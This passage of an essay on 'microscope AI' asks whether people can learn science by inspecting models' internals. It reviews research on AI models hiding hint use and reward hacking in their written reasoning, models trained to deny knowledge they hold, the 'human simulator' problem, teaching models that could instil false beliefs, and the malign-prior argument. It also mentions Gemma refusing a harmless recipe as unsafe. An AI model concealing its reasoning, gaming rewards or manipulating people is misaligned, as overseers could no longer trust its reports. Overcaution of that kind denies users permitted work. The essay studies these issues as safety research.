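Two replies seem good. First, ordinary training sometimes does produce real structure. Othello-GPT learned to represent a board, and Nanda's networks learned to place numbers on a circle, though nobody encouraged them to. Second, Posner and colleagues are aiming at autonomous discovery, in which the system itself has to hold the explanation. Microscope AI includes a person who can supply the missing part, as the mathematicians did in the knot project, so a network that contains only a clue can still be worth studying.

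These replies defend the weak sense of microscope AI, in which any true finding is a gain, but they don't help with the single-cell models. If measurements of undisturbed cells don't distinguish regulation from co-expression, better interpretation can't recover the difference, and a more cleanly organized network may not contain it either. Different data is the more promising remedy. Kendiukhov recommends training on experiments that disturb genes, and the linear model that performed best in the comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues is some evidence that this would work.

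### From a feature to a claim about the world

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a hypothesis about the world, since the model may work quite differently from the process that generated its data. Their principles mostly concern how to establish what happens inside a network, but together with the controls used in the studies above, they suggest a working procedure. Suppose a feature in a cell model suggests that gene A switches on gene B.

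1. Measure it in more than one way. Hu and colleagues point out that what researchers see depends partly on their method, and that even the choice to look for a neuron, a feature or a circuit is a hypothesis. In Othello-GPT, changing the labels from colours to "mine" and "theirs" changed the answer.

2. Run the same analysis on an untrained network. Probes could read about 74% of the Othello squares from a network that had learned nothing, so an accuracy of 75% on the trained one would have been almost worthless.

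3. Analyse the data without the model. If a plain correlation links A and B equally well, the model has contributed nothing. The stricter test that Kendiukhov recommends is to start with a prediction based on simple facts about each gene and see whether the link from the model improves it.

4. Intervene on the network, with random interventions as a control. A larger effect than the control's shows that the network uses the feature, but not what the feature does. Hu and colleagues give an example from songbirds. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, yet birds that lose the region permanently soon recover, because the sudden silencing also disturbs other regions. Networks can also compensate for a missing part. Researchers should therefore state in advance what the feature is supposed to compute, and which later activations should change and which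 should not.

5. Repeat the analysis on other models, with different random starts, sizes and designs. The details may differ while something more general stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders had different features that nevertheless covered the same region of activation space. But agreement between models trained on similar data is weak evidence about the world, since all of them may have learned the same misleading correlation.

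6. Test the claim outside the model. The test for genes A and B is to switch off A in living cells and measure B. For a claim that a pattern exists, with no claim about causes, new data may be enough, but the data must differ from the training data in a way that could expose a rule of thumb. The orbit transformer did almost perfectly on new solar systems, but those came from the same simulation.

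Only the last step, the test, can establish a claim about the world, and it can do so without the other five, as a proof can in mathematics. When a test is quick and cheap, a scientist can go straight to it. The earlier steps save work when there are too many candidates to test, as with the thousands of unexplained features in Simon and Zou's protein dictionaries.

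## Why look inside a model that can simply be asked?

Simon and Zou had Claude describe the features they found in a protein model. A biologist can also skip the protein model and ask Claude for ideas about proteins. This was barely possible in 2020, when Hubinger turned microscope AI into a two-step procedure, because language models could explain very little. The models of 2026 answer questions, write proofs and run experiments. People can now learn from a model by reading its internals, asking it, or studying what it produces. Asking and studying outputs usually take much less work, so inspecting the internals is worthwhile only where those methods fail or give up too much safety.

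### Asking a model for its reasons

Researchers can check a model's account of itself if they already know what happens inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and to do sums in some other way. Someone looking for a new method of addition would not have found it by asking the model.

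Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the settings its written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

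The mismatch between a model's stated and actual reasons seems rarer without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. But the test detects only contradictions, so it misses cases where a model gives the same wrong reason every time.

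Models do have some access to their own internals. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The experiment worked only because Lindsey knew which concept he had added, so even this evidence for asking models came from intervening inside the network.

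All of these models are from 2024 and 2025, and later models may explain themselves more accurately. But ordinary training rewards good answers and acceptable explanations without requiring the explanations to match the computation. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore warns against treating a fluent explanation as evidence of how the model works.

Asking a model to check an argument has similar limits. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after a checker called OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify, introduced in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), uses one component to propose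 possible errors in each part of the argument and another to judge whether each is real and serious. Models are better at judging a specific objection than at deciding whether a whole proof is sound.

### Asking a model what is true

A scientist may not care how a model reached its answer, as long as the answer reports what the model represents as true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, called the problem of getting such a report "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the action whose predicted video looks best. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, even though the model may represent the theft internally because it needs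 to do so to predict the video.

The obvious remedy is to train a second model, the reporter, to read the first one's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for cases they can judge. At least two kinds of reporter do well on this training:

- A direct translator reads whether the model represents the diamond as present.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

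A model trained to answer questions might report what it knows, or it might act as a human simulator and give the answer a person would give. These two behaviors produce the same answers whenever people are right, so training on those cases cannot distinguish between them. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator matches the labels and scores higher. The answers differ when the model knows something people don't, which is where a scientist most wants an answer.

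More accurate labels help only up to the limit of what people can find out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore looked for ways to train the reporter that would favour direct translation. They found a counterexample to each of their proposals, but they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and one that works for ordinary models may be easier to find.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. They took pairs of contradictory statements, x⁺ and x⁻, and searched the activations for a direction that assigns probabilities p to them so as to minimise

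(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second rules out answering ½ to everything. The resulting direction was on average 4% more accurate than the model's own answers. But other things besides truth are consistent under negation. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added a character's opinion to each text, the method recovered that opinion instead of the truth.

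Probes trained on easy questions seem to work reasonably well on harder ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the activations recovered 89% of the accuracy gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The errors and their trigger were known in advance, which makes this case much easier than the vault case.

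Clever questioning sometimes does better than inspection. Cywiński and colleagues (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In most of their tests, the best way to uncover the secret was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. Methods that read the activations also helped. Anyone who argues for inspection because models may lie has to compare it with this kind of questioning, not just with a direct question.

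### Learning from moves and structures

Filan said that Go players had learned from the programs' outputs, not their internals. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues measured how much the players had learned. They collected 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 and used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The comparison took 58 billion simulated game patterns. They also counted a move as novel if it produced a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the data.

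The quality of professional Go play improved markedly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Novel moves became more common and more strongly associated with good play. This evidence is on a far larger scale than the grandmaster study's 13 chess concepts, and the players needed no interpretability tools. But the comparison is before-and-after with no control group, and an AI program judged the moves, so agreeing with AI counts as improvement even where the program is wrong.

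People who study a model's outputs notice mainly what they have words for. For example, chess writers found habits in AlphaZero's games such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board. Schut and colleagues consider this still an analysis of the machine through human concepts, and give that as a reason for looking inside.

A model's outputs can also be right without answering the main question. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, has given biologists more than 200 million predicted structures. A structure shows where the atoms end up, but not how the chain folds into that shape. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current Structure Prediction Methods Are Not Learning the Physics of Protein Folding*, compared experimental data on folding with the pathways implied by several predictors, including AlphaFold, and found a weak match at best.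 But Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) found that AlphaFold could rank candidate structures well without the evolutionary data it usually relies on, which suggests that it has learned something like an energy function. If so, the network contains some physics that doesn't appear in the structures it produces, and nobody can ask AlphaFold about that physics because it has no language.

### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

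Mathematics should be the best case for learning from a model's outputs, because the output is an argument. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the computing power of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports, citing the repository, that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

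Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day of publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. By late November about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain serious errors. OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems that it checked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that experts confirmed the mistakes but the main conclusions survived revision.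 So far the theorems look considerably more reliable than the written proofs.

A Lean proof settles whether a theorem is true, provided that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but it doesn't settle whether the readable argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked for that proof in Lean, the model returned a correct one based on the correct factors, so the theorem passed the check without exposing the error in the original argument.

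Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of its input, while the nearest Lean version needs five and has a different proof. They say that Lean has not confirmed the written proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. As in the addition example, a reader who studies the explanation may be studying something other than what produced the certified answer.

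Even a correct proof may not teach people much. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards this conjecture for much of her career. She could not read the paper without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". She got further when she asked GPT-6 Astra what one part of the construction achieves, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. A later OpenAI proof, that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics exists mathematically, runs to 1,147 pages. The physicists who vouched for it had checked that its Lean version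 stated the right problem, but they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

The ideas are at least written down, and people have started to extract them. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to read 38 of the 372 families and list the reusable devices in each proof, with a provisional judgement of whether each is new. Many are established methods applied in unfamiliar settings, such as a 1983 theorem about maps without fixed points applied to a question about groups. One lemma has already led to a further result about circuits, though the proof of that result has not yet appeared. Even a correct proof can leave out what a reader wants. For example, one family establishes that a faster way to multiply matrices exists without giving the algorithm. Xie verified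 none of the proofs and found no new theory on the scale of the largest in modern mathematics.

Asking models has produced much more mathematics than inspecting them has. Inspection led to a few theorems about knots and Dyck paths after a good deal of work by specialists, while models now produce results by the hundred when asked. Results checked by the proof checker Lean are also easy to trust, because their truth doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but few other subjects have anything like Lean.

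### A model that teaches

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) recommends something close to Moshkovitz's exchange with Astra. In agentic interpretability, a person learns about a model by talking with it, while the model tracks what the person understands and adapts its explanations. The paper compares the model to a teacher, whose success depends on how well the student understands. Kim, who was also the senior author of the grandmaster study, and her colleagues hope that people could learn superhuman concepts this way instead of falling further behind the models.

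Unlike a feature dictionary, a good teacher can find out which step confused a student, try another example, and leave out what the student already knows. The grandmasters had no such help, and couldn't ask AlphaZero why the queen should retreat.

One drawback of asking a model is that the results are hard to reproduce. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* points out that the explanation depends on the path of the conversation, so another researcher who asks different follow-up questions may get a different explanation. This matters less if the person asking comes away with a claim that others can test.

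The second concern is safety, which is the larger one for microscope AI. Byrnes's argument for microscopes doesn't cover a teaching model, because its whole purpose is to adapt to the student, and that requires computing how its words will affect them. The skill it uses to find an explanation the student will understand can also find one the student will believe, even if it is false. The student's feeling of having understood doesn't protect against this, because a human simulator would be very good at producing that feeling. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives up completeness for interactivity and relies on a cooperative model, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might deceive.

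People can reduce the risk by testing what they learn on problems the model didn't choose. A chess player can try a new idea against a different engine, and a biologist can run the experiment. But these tests check single claims and don't show which claims the model left out. A lab that relies on a model to teach it is using that model for real work, so it has given up the part of Hubinger's proposal that protected it from the model's choices.

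### What only inspection can reach

Inspecting a model has no special advantage when people can verify the knowledge independently, as with a theorem, a strong move or a drug that kills bacteria. It is then worth doing only if it takes less effort than other methods, and in mathematics it currently takes more. The same is true of many patterns in models that have no language. For example, Ludwig and Mullainathan found judges' preference for well-groomed defendants without reading the model's activations.

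Looking inside a model can reveal knowledge that its outputs don't carry, including the methods it uses. Claude adds numbers along two paths, but it explained its addition as the method taught in school. A network can also compute something on the way to an answer and then discard it. For example, the chess network Leela computed winning moves that its final output overrode. AlphaFold may likewise hold an energy function that its outputs don't show.

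The vault is the hardest case because if a model represents something that its reports leave out, every further question goes through the process that left it out. In principle, a probe avoids this problem because it does not need the model's cooperation. But the probes that have worked so far looked for a lie that the researchers had planted, and a direction that tracks truth on easy questions could instead track what a human would believe on hard ones. People can also use inspection to check the other two routes, by testing whether a stated reason played any part in the answer. A scientist could ask the model first and inspect it only for the few answers that matter, which is far more practical than reading the whole network.

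## Could a model's concepts be beyond human understanding?

Even a scientist who inspects a model only for the few answers that matter has to understand what they find. This could become harder as models improve, because a model that knows more than people may also organise its knowledge differently. Olah expected models to become easier to read for a while, and then eventually harder.

### Olah's curve

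*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a graph Olah liked to draw of how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. The curve starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a simple model such as a linear regression. It then drops, Olah thought, because middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. Stronger models can express the right concepts, so the curve climbs again until about human level. Beyond that, he guessed, concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien", and the curve falls.

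Nobody disputes the first part, but the evidence for the rest is thin. Olah supported the climb with one comparison, in which the image network InceptionV1 has clearer concepts than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. The trend doesn't seem to have continued in image networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activate a particular unit of a network strongly or weakly, then asked them which of two new images would activate it. Across nine networks, neither more parameters nor more training data made the units easier to interpret, and none of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1.

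Looking at single units is an imperfect test of whether people can understand a model's concepts, because a network can spread a clear feature over many units. Sparse autoencoders look for such features, but even a very large one trained on GPT-4 missed a lot. So a stronger model may have more concepts for people to study, even if each one is no harder to understand.

The last part of Olah's curve is mostly untested. In chess networks, human concepts explain less of the later layers than of the early ones, which is compatible with alien concepts. But this evidence compares layers within one network, while the curve compares networks of different strength. It is also unclear how anyone could tell whether a concept is crisp if they can't interpret it. One possible test is Schut's filter, which kept a concept only if a weaker network could learn it from examples.

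### Four ways to be out of reach

The simplest reason a model's concept can seem alien is that people have no word for it. Someone who never studied relativity may have no word for rapidity, which appeared in the curves of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. They could still learn what the curve does, name it and use it. A definition and some examples are enough to overcome this kind of limit.

Other concepts have too many parts to hold in mind. Olah thought that a readable version of a large network might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Nobody remembers the whole kernel, but programmers can understand any part they need because other programmers divided it into parts that make sense separately. People can often overcome length this way, with notes, software and a division of labour. This approach works much less well if every part depends on all the others.

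Interpretability tools may also miss a simple concept. A search for single directions, like the one by Schut and colleagues in AlphaZero, could miss the circles in Nanda's addition network, because describing a position on a circle takes two directions. Anyone who knows to look for circles can understand the network's method with school trigonometry, so better tools can overcome this limit.

The remaining possibility is a concept that no person could grasp, however good the tools and the teaching. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the elements that matter for justifying its results. It is essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. By this standard, scientists learn from large simulations that may be essentially opaque to everyone, since nobody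 lives long enough to check every step.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn et al., 2022) uses a standard that is easier to meet, under which a scientist understands a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Someone can understand temperature in this way without knowing where any individual molecule is. By this standard, a concept is beyond people only if they could never learn to anticipate its consequences.

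No one has confirmed that any model's concept is beyond human understanding, and failed teaching makes this hard to confirm. The grandmasters failed to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but they saw only a few examples of each and got no description. With a description or more practice, they might have learned them.

### Do good models converge on the same concepts?

How often people will meet alien concepts depends partly on whether some concepts fit the world better than others. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks they do, and calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A tyre contains an enormous number of air molecules, but almost everything about them that matters to the wheel comes down to a few quantities such as pressure and temperature. Wentworth expects very different minds to settle on the same summaries, because the world determines which details matter at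 a distance. If he is right, people could learn most of a superhuman model's concepts. The concepts would also tend to be short to describe, since each one leaves out most of the detail.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. The paper conjectures that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

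Researchers can compare a vision model with a language model by giving one a set of photographs and the other the matching captions. A local measure finds each photograph's k nearest neighbours in the vision model and counts how many of their captions are also among the k nearest to that photograph's caption in the language model. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

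Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that these scores can rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. Suppose two unrelated models represent the same n items with d₁ and d₂ numbers each. A global score builds on the sum of the squared covariances between the two sets of numbers. This sum ought to be zero for unrelated models, but if the numbers are standardised, its average is

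d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

Even after rescaling, the score's chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so models twice as wide look about twice as similar by chance. The local score's chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand items. Depth inflates both scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

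Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that they no longer matched, recomputing the score many times, and counting only the part of the real score that exceeded the shuffled scores. The convergence in global measures largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but no longer in how far away those neighbours were.

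Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) consider global convergence an open question because, as they show in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the correction for choosing the best layer can itself remove the global trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

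Some of the similarity between models doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made the models less alike. The trained models were most similar in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning fails.

There is fairly good evidence that models agree about which things are alike, but much weaker evidence that they agree on anything more. Their agreement is also little evidence for or against superhuman knowledge. Language models learn from human writing, and people wrote the captions, so the models may agree because they absorbed human categories. Models can also converge on something people lack.

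Image networks seem to learn patterns that mean nothing to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, although people still saw a dog. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's mistaken answer and trained a new network on these photographs alone. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network recognised the contents of ordinary photographs far better than chance. It must have learned from faint patterns in the altered photographs that also predict what is in ordinary ones. Different networks tend to learn similar patterns, which helps to explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another.

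These patterns are the best candidates for concepts that people can't grasp. A person can compute and magnify them, but nobody has learned to look at a photograph and predict how they will affect a network's output. But they may be quirks of how people collected the photographs, in which case they contain little knowledge about cats. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) cite such altered inputs as a reason to doubt that larger models will close the gap between models and people, and they expect superhuman models to widen it.

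### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose to narrow the gap between human and machine concepts by coining words for the concepts that only people or only models have. They argue that useful words are neither too specific, like a word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table, nor too general, like "thing". A new word also makes it harder for researchers to read their own ideas into a model. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", and Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

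In their method, they add a word w to a language model's vocabulary and freeze everything else. They then adjust only the word's embedding E_w, the list of numbers that represents it, to

minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y₊, y₋)

Here x is a prompt that contains the new word, y₊ is a response that shows the concept, and y₋ is one that doesn't. The loss L is low when the model prefers y₊. When the new word is absent, the model behaves exactly as before.

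In two of their first three tests, they taught Google's open model Gemma a human concept, response length in one and variety among responses in the other. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma mostly said 5 or 7, and it had only about a 20% chance of finding a hidden number after 100 guesses. It did much better with the new word for variety.

Only the third test tried to communicate a concept from the machine to humans. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused, saying the recipe might be unsafe. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word had captured something about its preferences. But the effect was small, with average scores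 of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 for the two kinds of response.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, a new word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had never seen a definition.

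Such a description could be made up, so the researchers replaced the new word with the description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. Descriptions that a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers closed 83% of the gap on average, while Gemma's most common one-word synonyms closed 25%.

Some of the translations were bad, which the average doesn't show. The word that made Gemma overuse "like" closed 103% of the gap, but its description closed only 32%. The description of the word for wrong answers closed 127%, which means it exaggerated the behaviour. It included instructions to refuse or to write random characters. A description can therefore score well by causing a different behaviour.

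Gemma also gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained to produce one-sentence answers. The synonym made no sense to them, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

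Most of these concepts were already familiar to people. The least familiar was a response that would be more probable under a stronger model, Gemini, than a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 28% of the time when the researchers put examples in the prompt, and 67% of the time when they used a trained word. A trained word can evidently convey a concept to the model that a handful of examples doesn't. Whether it can convey one to a person is still untested, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

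### What a model uses but doesn't report

Asking a model what a word means works only for concepts that the model can put into words. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to measure how much of a model's activity that covers. Their main subject was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For an activation h at some layer, they compute

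scores = W · J · h

J is the average effect of small changes in h on the model's final layer, taken over a thousand prompts and over the current and later words. W is the model's own matrix for turning the final layer into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that h disposes the model to say, now or later. (The full method also normalises J · h before multiplying by W.)

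One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" scored highly, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The part of the activations that a few such word directions can describe never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, but it had far more effect on what the model said than the rest did. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into these two parts and tried to change which item the model said it was thinking of. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

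Some of what lies outside that part is useful to the model. To continue a passage with lines of even width, the model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared among the high-scoring words, and altering the directions for numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. The same alteration changed its answer to 65. The model had been using a count that it would not have mentioned unless asked.

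A comparison with sparse autoencoder features suggests that most of the other 90% concerns grammar and other low-level bookkeeping, not alien knowledge. But the method has one direction for each entry in the model's vocabulary, so it is worst at finding concepts without a name, which are what a scientist most wants. Even "prompt injection", a familiar term for instructions hidden in a model's input, shows up as two separate words. At some points, the highest-scoring words made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that they failed to recognise.

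There is also slight support for the rising part of Olah's curve. Exchanges like the one between "spider" and "ant" succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three models, and in 70% on each of the two larger ones. But the tests covered only three models, all from Anthropic, and Anthropic's own researchers ran them.

### AI as a translator

A list of single words can't express how concepts fit together, so other researchers train models to describe activations in sentences. One design turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods require more resources and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

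Rebuilding the activation is a good check that the text contains the right information, but it doesn't show that a person could get that information from the text. The "lack" example makes this a practical worry, because two models responded to a meaning that no human reader would have guessed. Plug-in evaluation has the same weakness, and so does any other test in which one model writes a description and another uses it.

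Hubinger thought Olah's curve fell at the end because it assumed an unaided human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, a person assisted by AI, he thought interpretability might keep rising or at least level off. This would help an audit reach a verdict on whether the model is safe. It would help less with learning from the model, because the person has to understand the concepts themselves, even if an assistant already does.

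The translation therefore needs a test on people. Researchers could give two groups the same examples of a concept, adding the model's description for one group and a plausible but false description for the other. Both groups would then predict what the model does in new cases, without the translator's help. If the first group does no better, the description hasn't helped, however clear it seemed. Krenn and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a referee questions a student and the teacher separately about a theory's consequences in new contexts. They designed it to find out whether an artificial teacher understands the theory, but the student's answers would also show whether the teacher's explanation had worked.

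## What dangers remain if a powerful model is trained but never deployed?

Studying a model may be safer than deploying it, even if people understand only a little of what it knows. An undeployed model can't mislead millions of users or spend a company's money. But developers still have to train and test it, store its parameters and interpret what they find, and things can go wrong at each stage.

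### Predictors that have to search

Hubinger's procedure requires a model that performs no optimisation, but he doubted that a good predictor can always meet this condition. Suppose a model is predicting a grandmaster's next move from the record of a game. Grandmasters usually play good moves, so a model that can find good moves will predict better. The same applies to predicting what price a shop will set or how a general will respond to an attack. Any model of the world that can answer "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x" probably has to run some kind of optimisation. Hubinger concluded that developers would have to keep the model from facing such questions, get it to estimate the answers without optimising, or find a way to make the optimisation safe.

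Making the optimisation safe seems the most promising route, because a model can search on a character's behalf without having a goal of its own. A model that predicts a grandmaster uses the grandmaster's goal temporarily, and its search produces only a prediction. A dangerous learned optimiser would use its own goal to choose what to output. This distinction makes the audit harder, because a test that flags every search would reject every good predictor of people. Auditors would have to work out what each search is for. The discovery of look-ahead in Leela's chess network didn't raise this problem, because the network's task was known to be finding winning moves.

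Developers can also reduce the problem by choosing the training data. Another proposal on Hubinger's list, STEM AI, trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Such a model would have little reason to learn about people, which would make it worse at tricking them. Hubinger also thinks that modelling agents makes a model more likely to become an agent itself. But a STEM-only model couldn't help with questions such as why judges jail some defendants and release others. Limiting the data also doesn't guarantee safety, because a model that reasons only about its own subject could still create another model that reasons about more.

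### Could a perfect predictor be malign?

Hubinger also cites an argument by Paul Christiano about an idealised predictor that uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. This predictor considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data, and gives each one a weight that depends on its length:

weight = 2^(−length in bits)

The ideal predictor keeps the programs whose output matches the data so far and takes a weighted average of their predictions for what comes next. Its total error is at most ℓ bits worse than that of any program ℓ bits long, so if a short program predicts the data well, the ideal predictor soon will too.

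Christiano worries about what some of the short programs contain. Very short programs can produce complex behavior, as Conway's Game of Life does with a grid of cells that follows a few fixed rules. According to Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a simple program can simulate a whole universe, and agents with preferences may evolve there. They might want to influence other universes where somebody relies on the prior to make decisions. They could simulate that person's observations exactly, then change the simulation at an important moment. Until then, their program would predict perfectly and keep its weight.

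This program would have to compete with the true explanation. Each program must specify its own laws of physics and starting conditions. The true program also needs directions to the observer, while the rival needs directions to one of its simulations. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains that the rival's directions might be shorter because its agents would simulate only decision-makers, whereas the true program has to specify that the data come from a decision-maker rather than the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Each bit saved doubles a program's weight, so directions 20 bits shorter would give the rival about a million times the weight of the true program, if everything else were equal.

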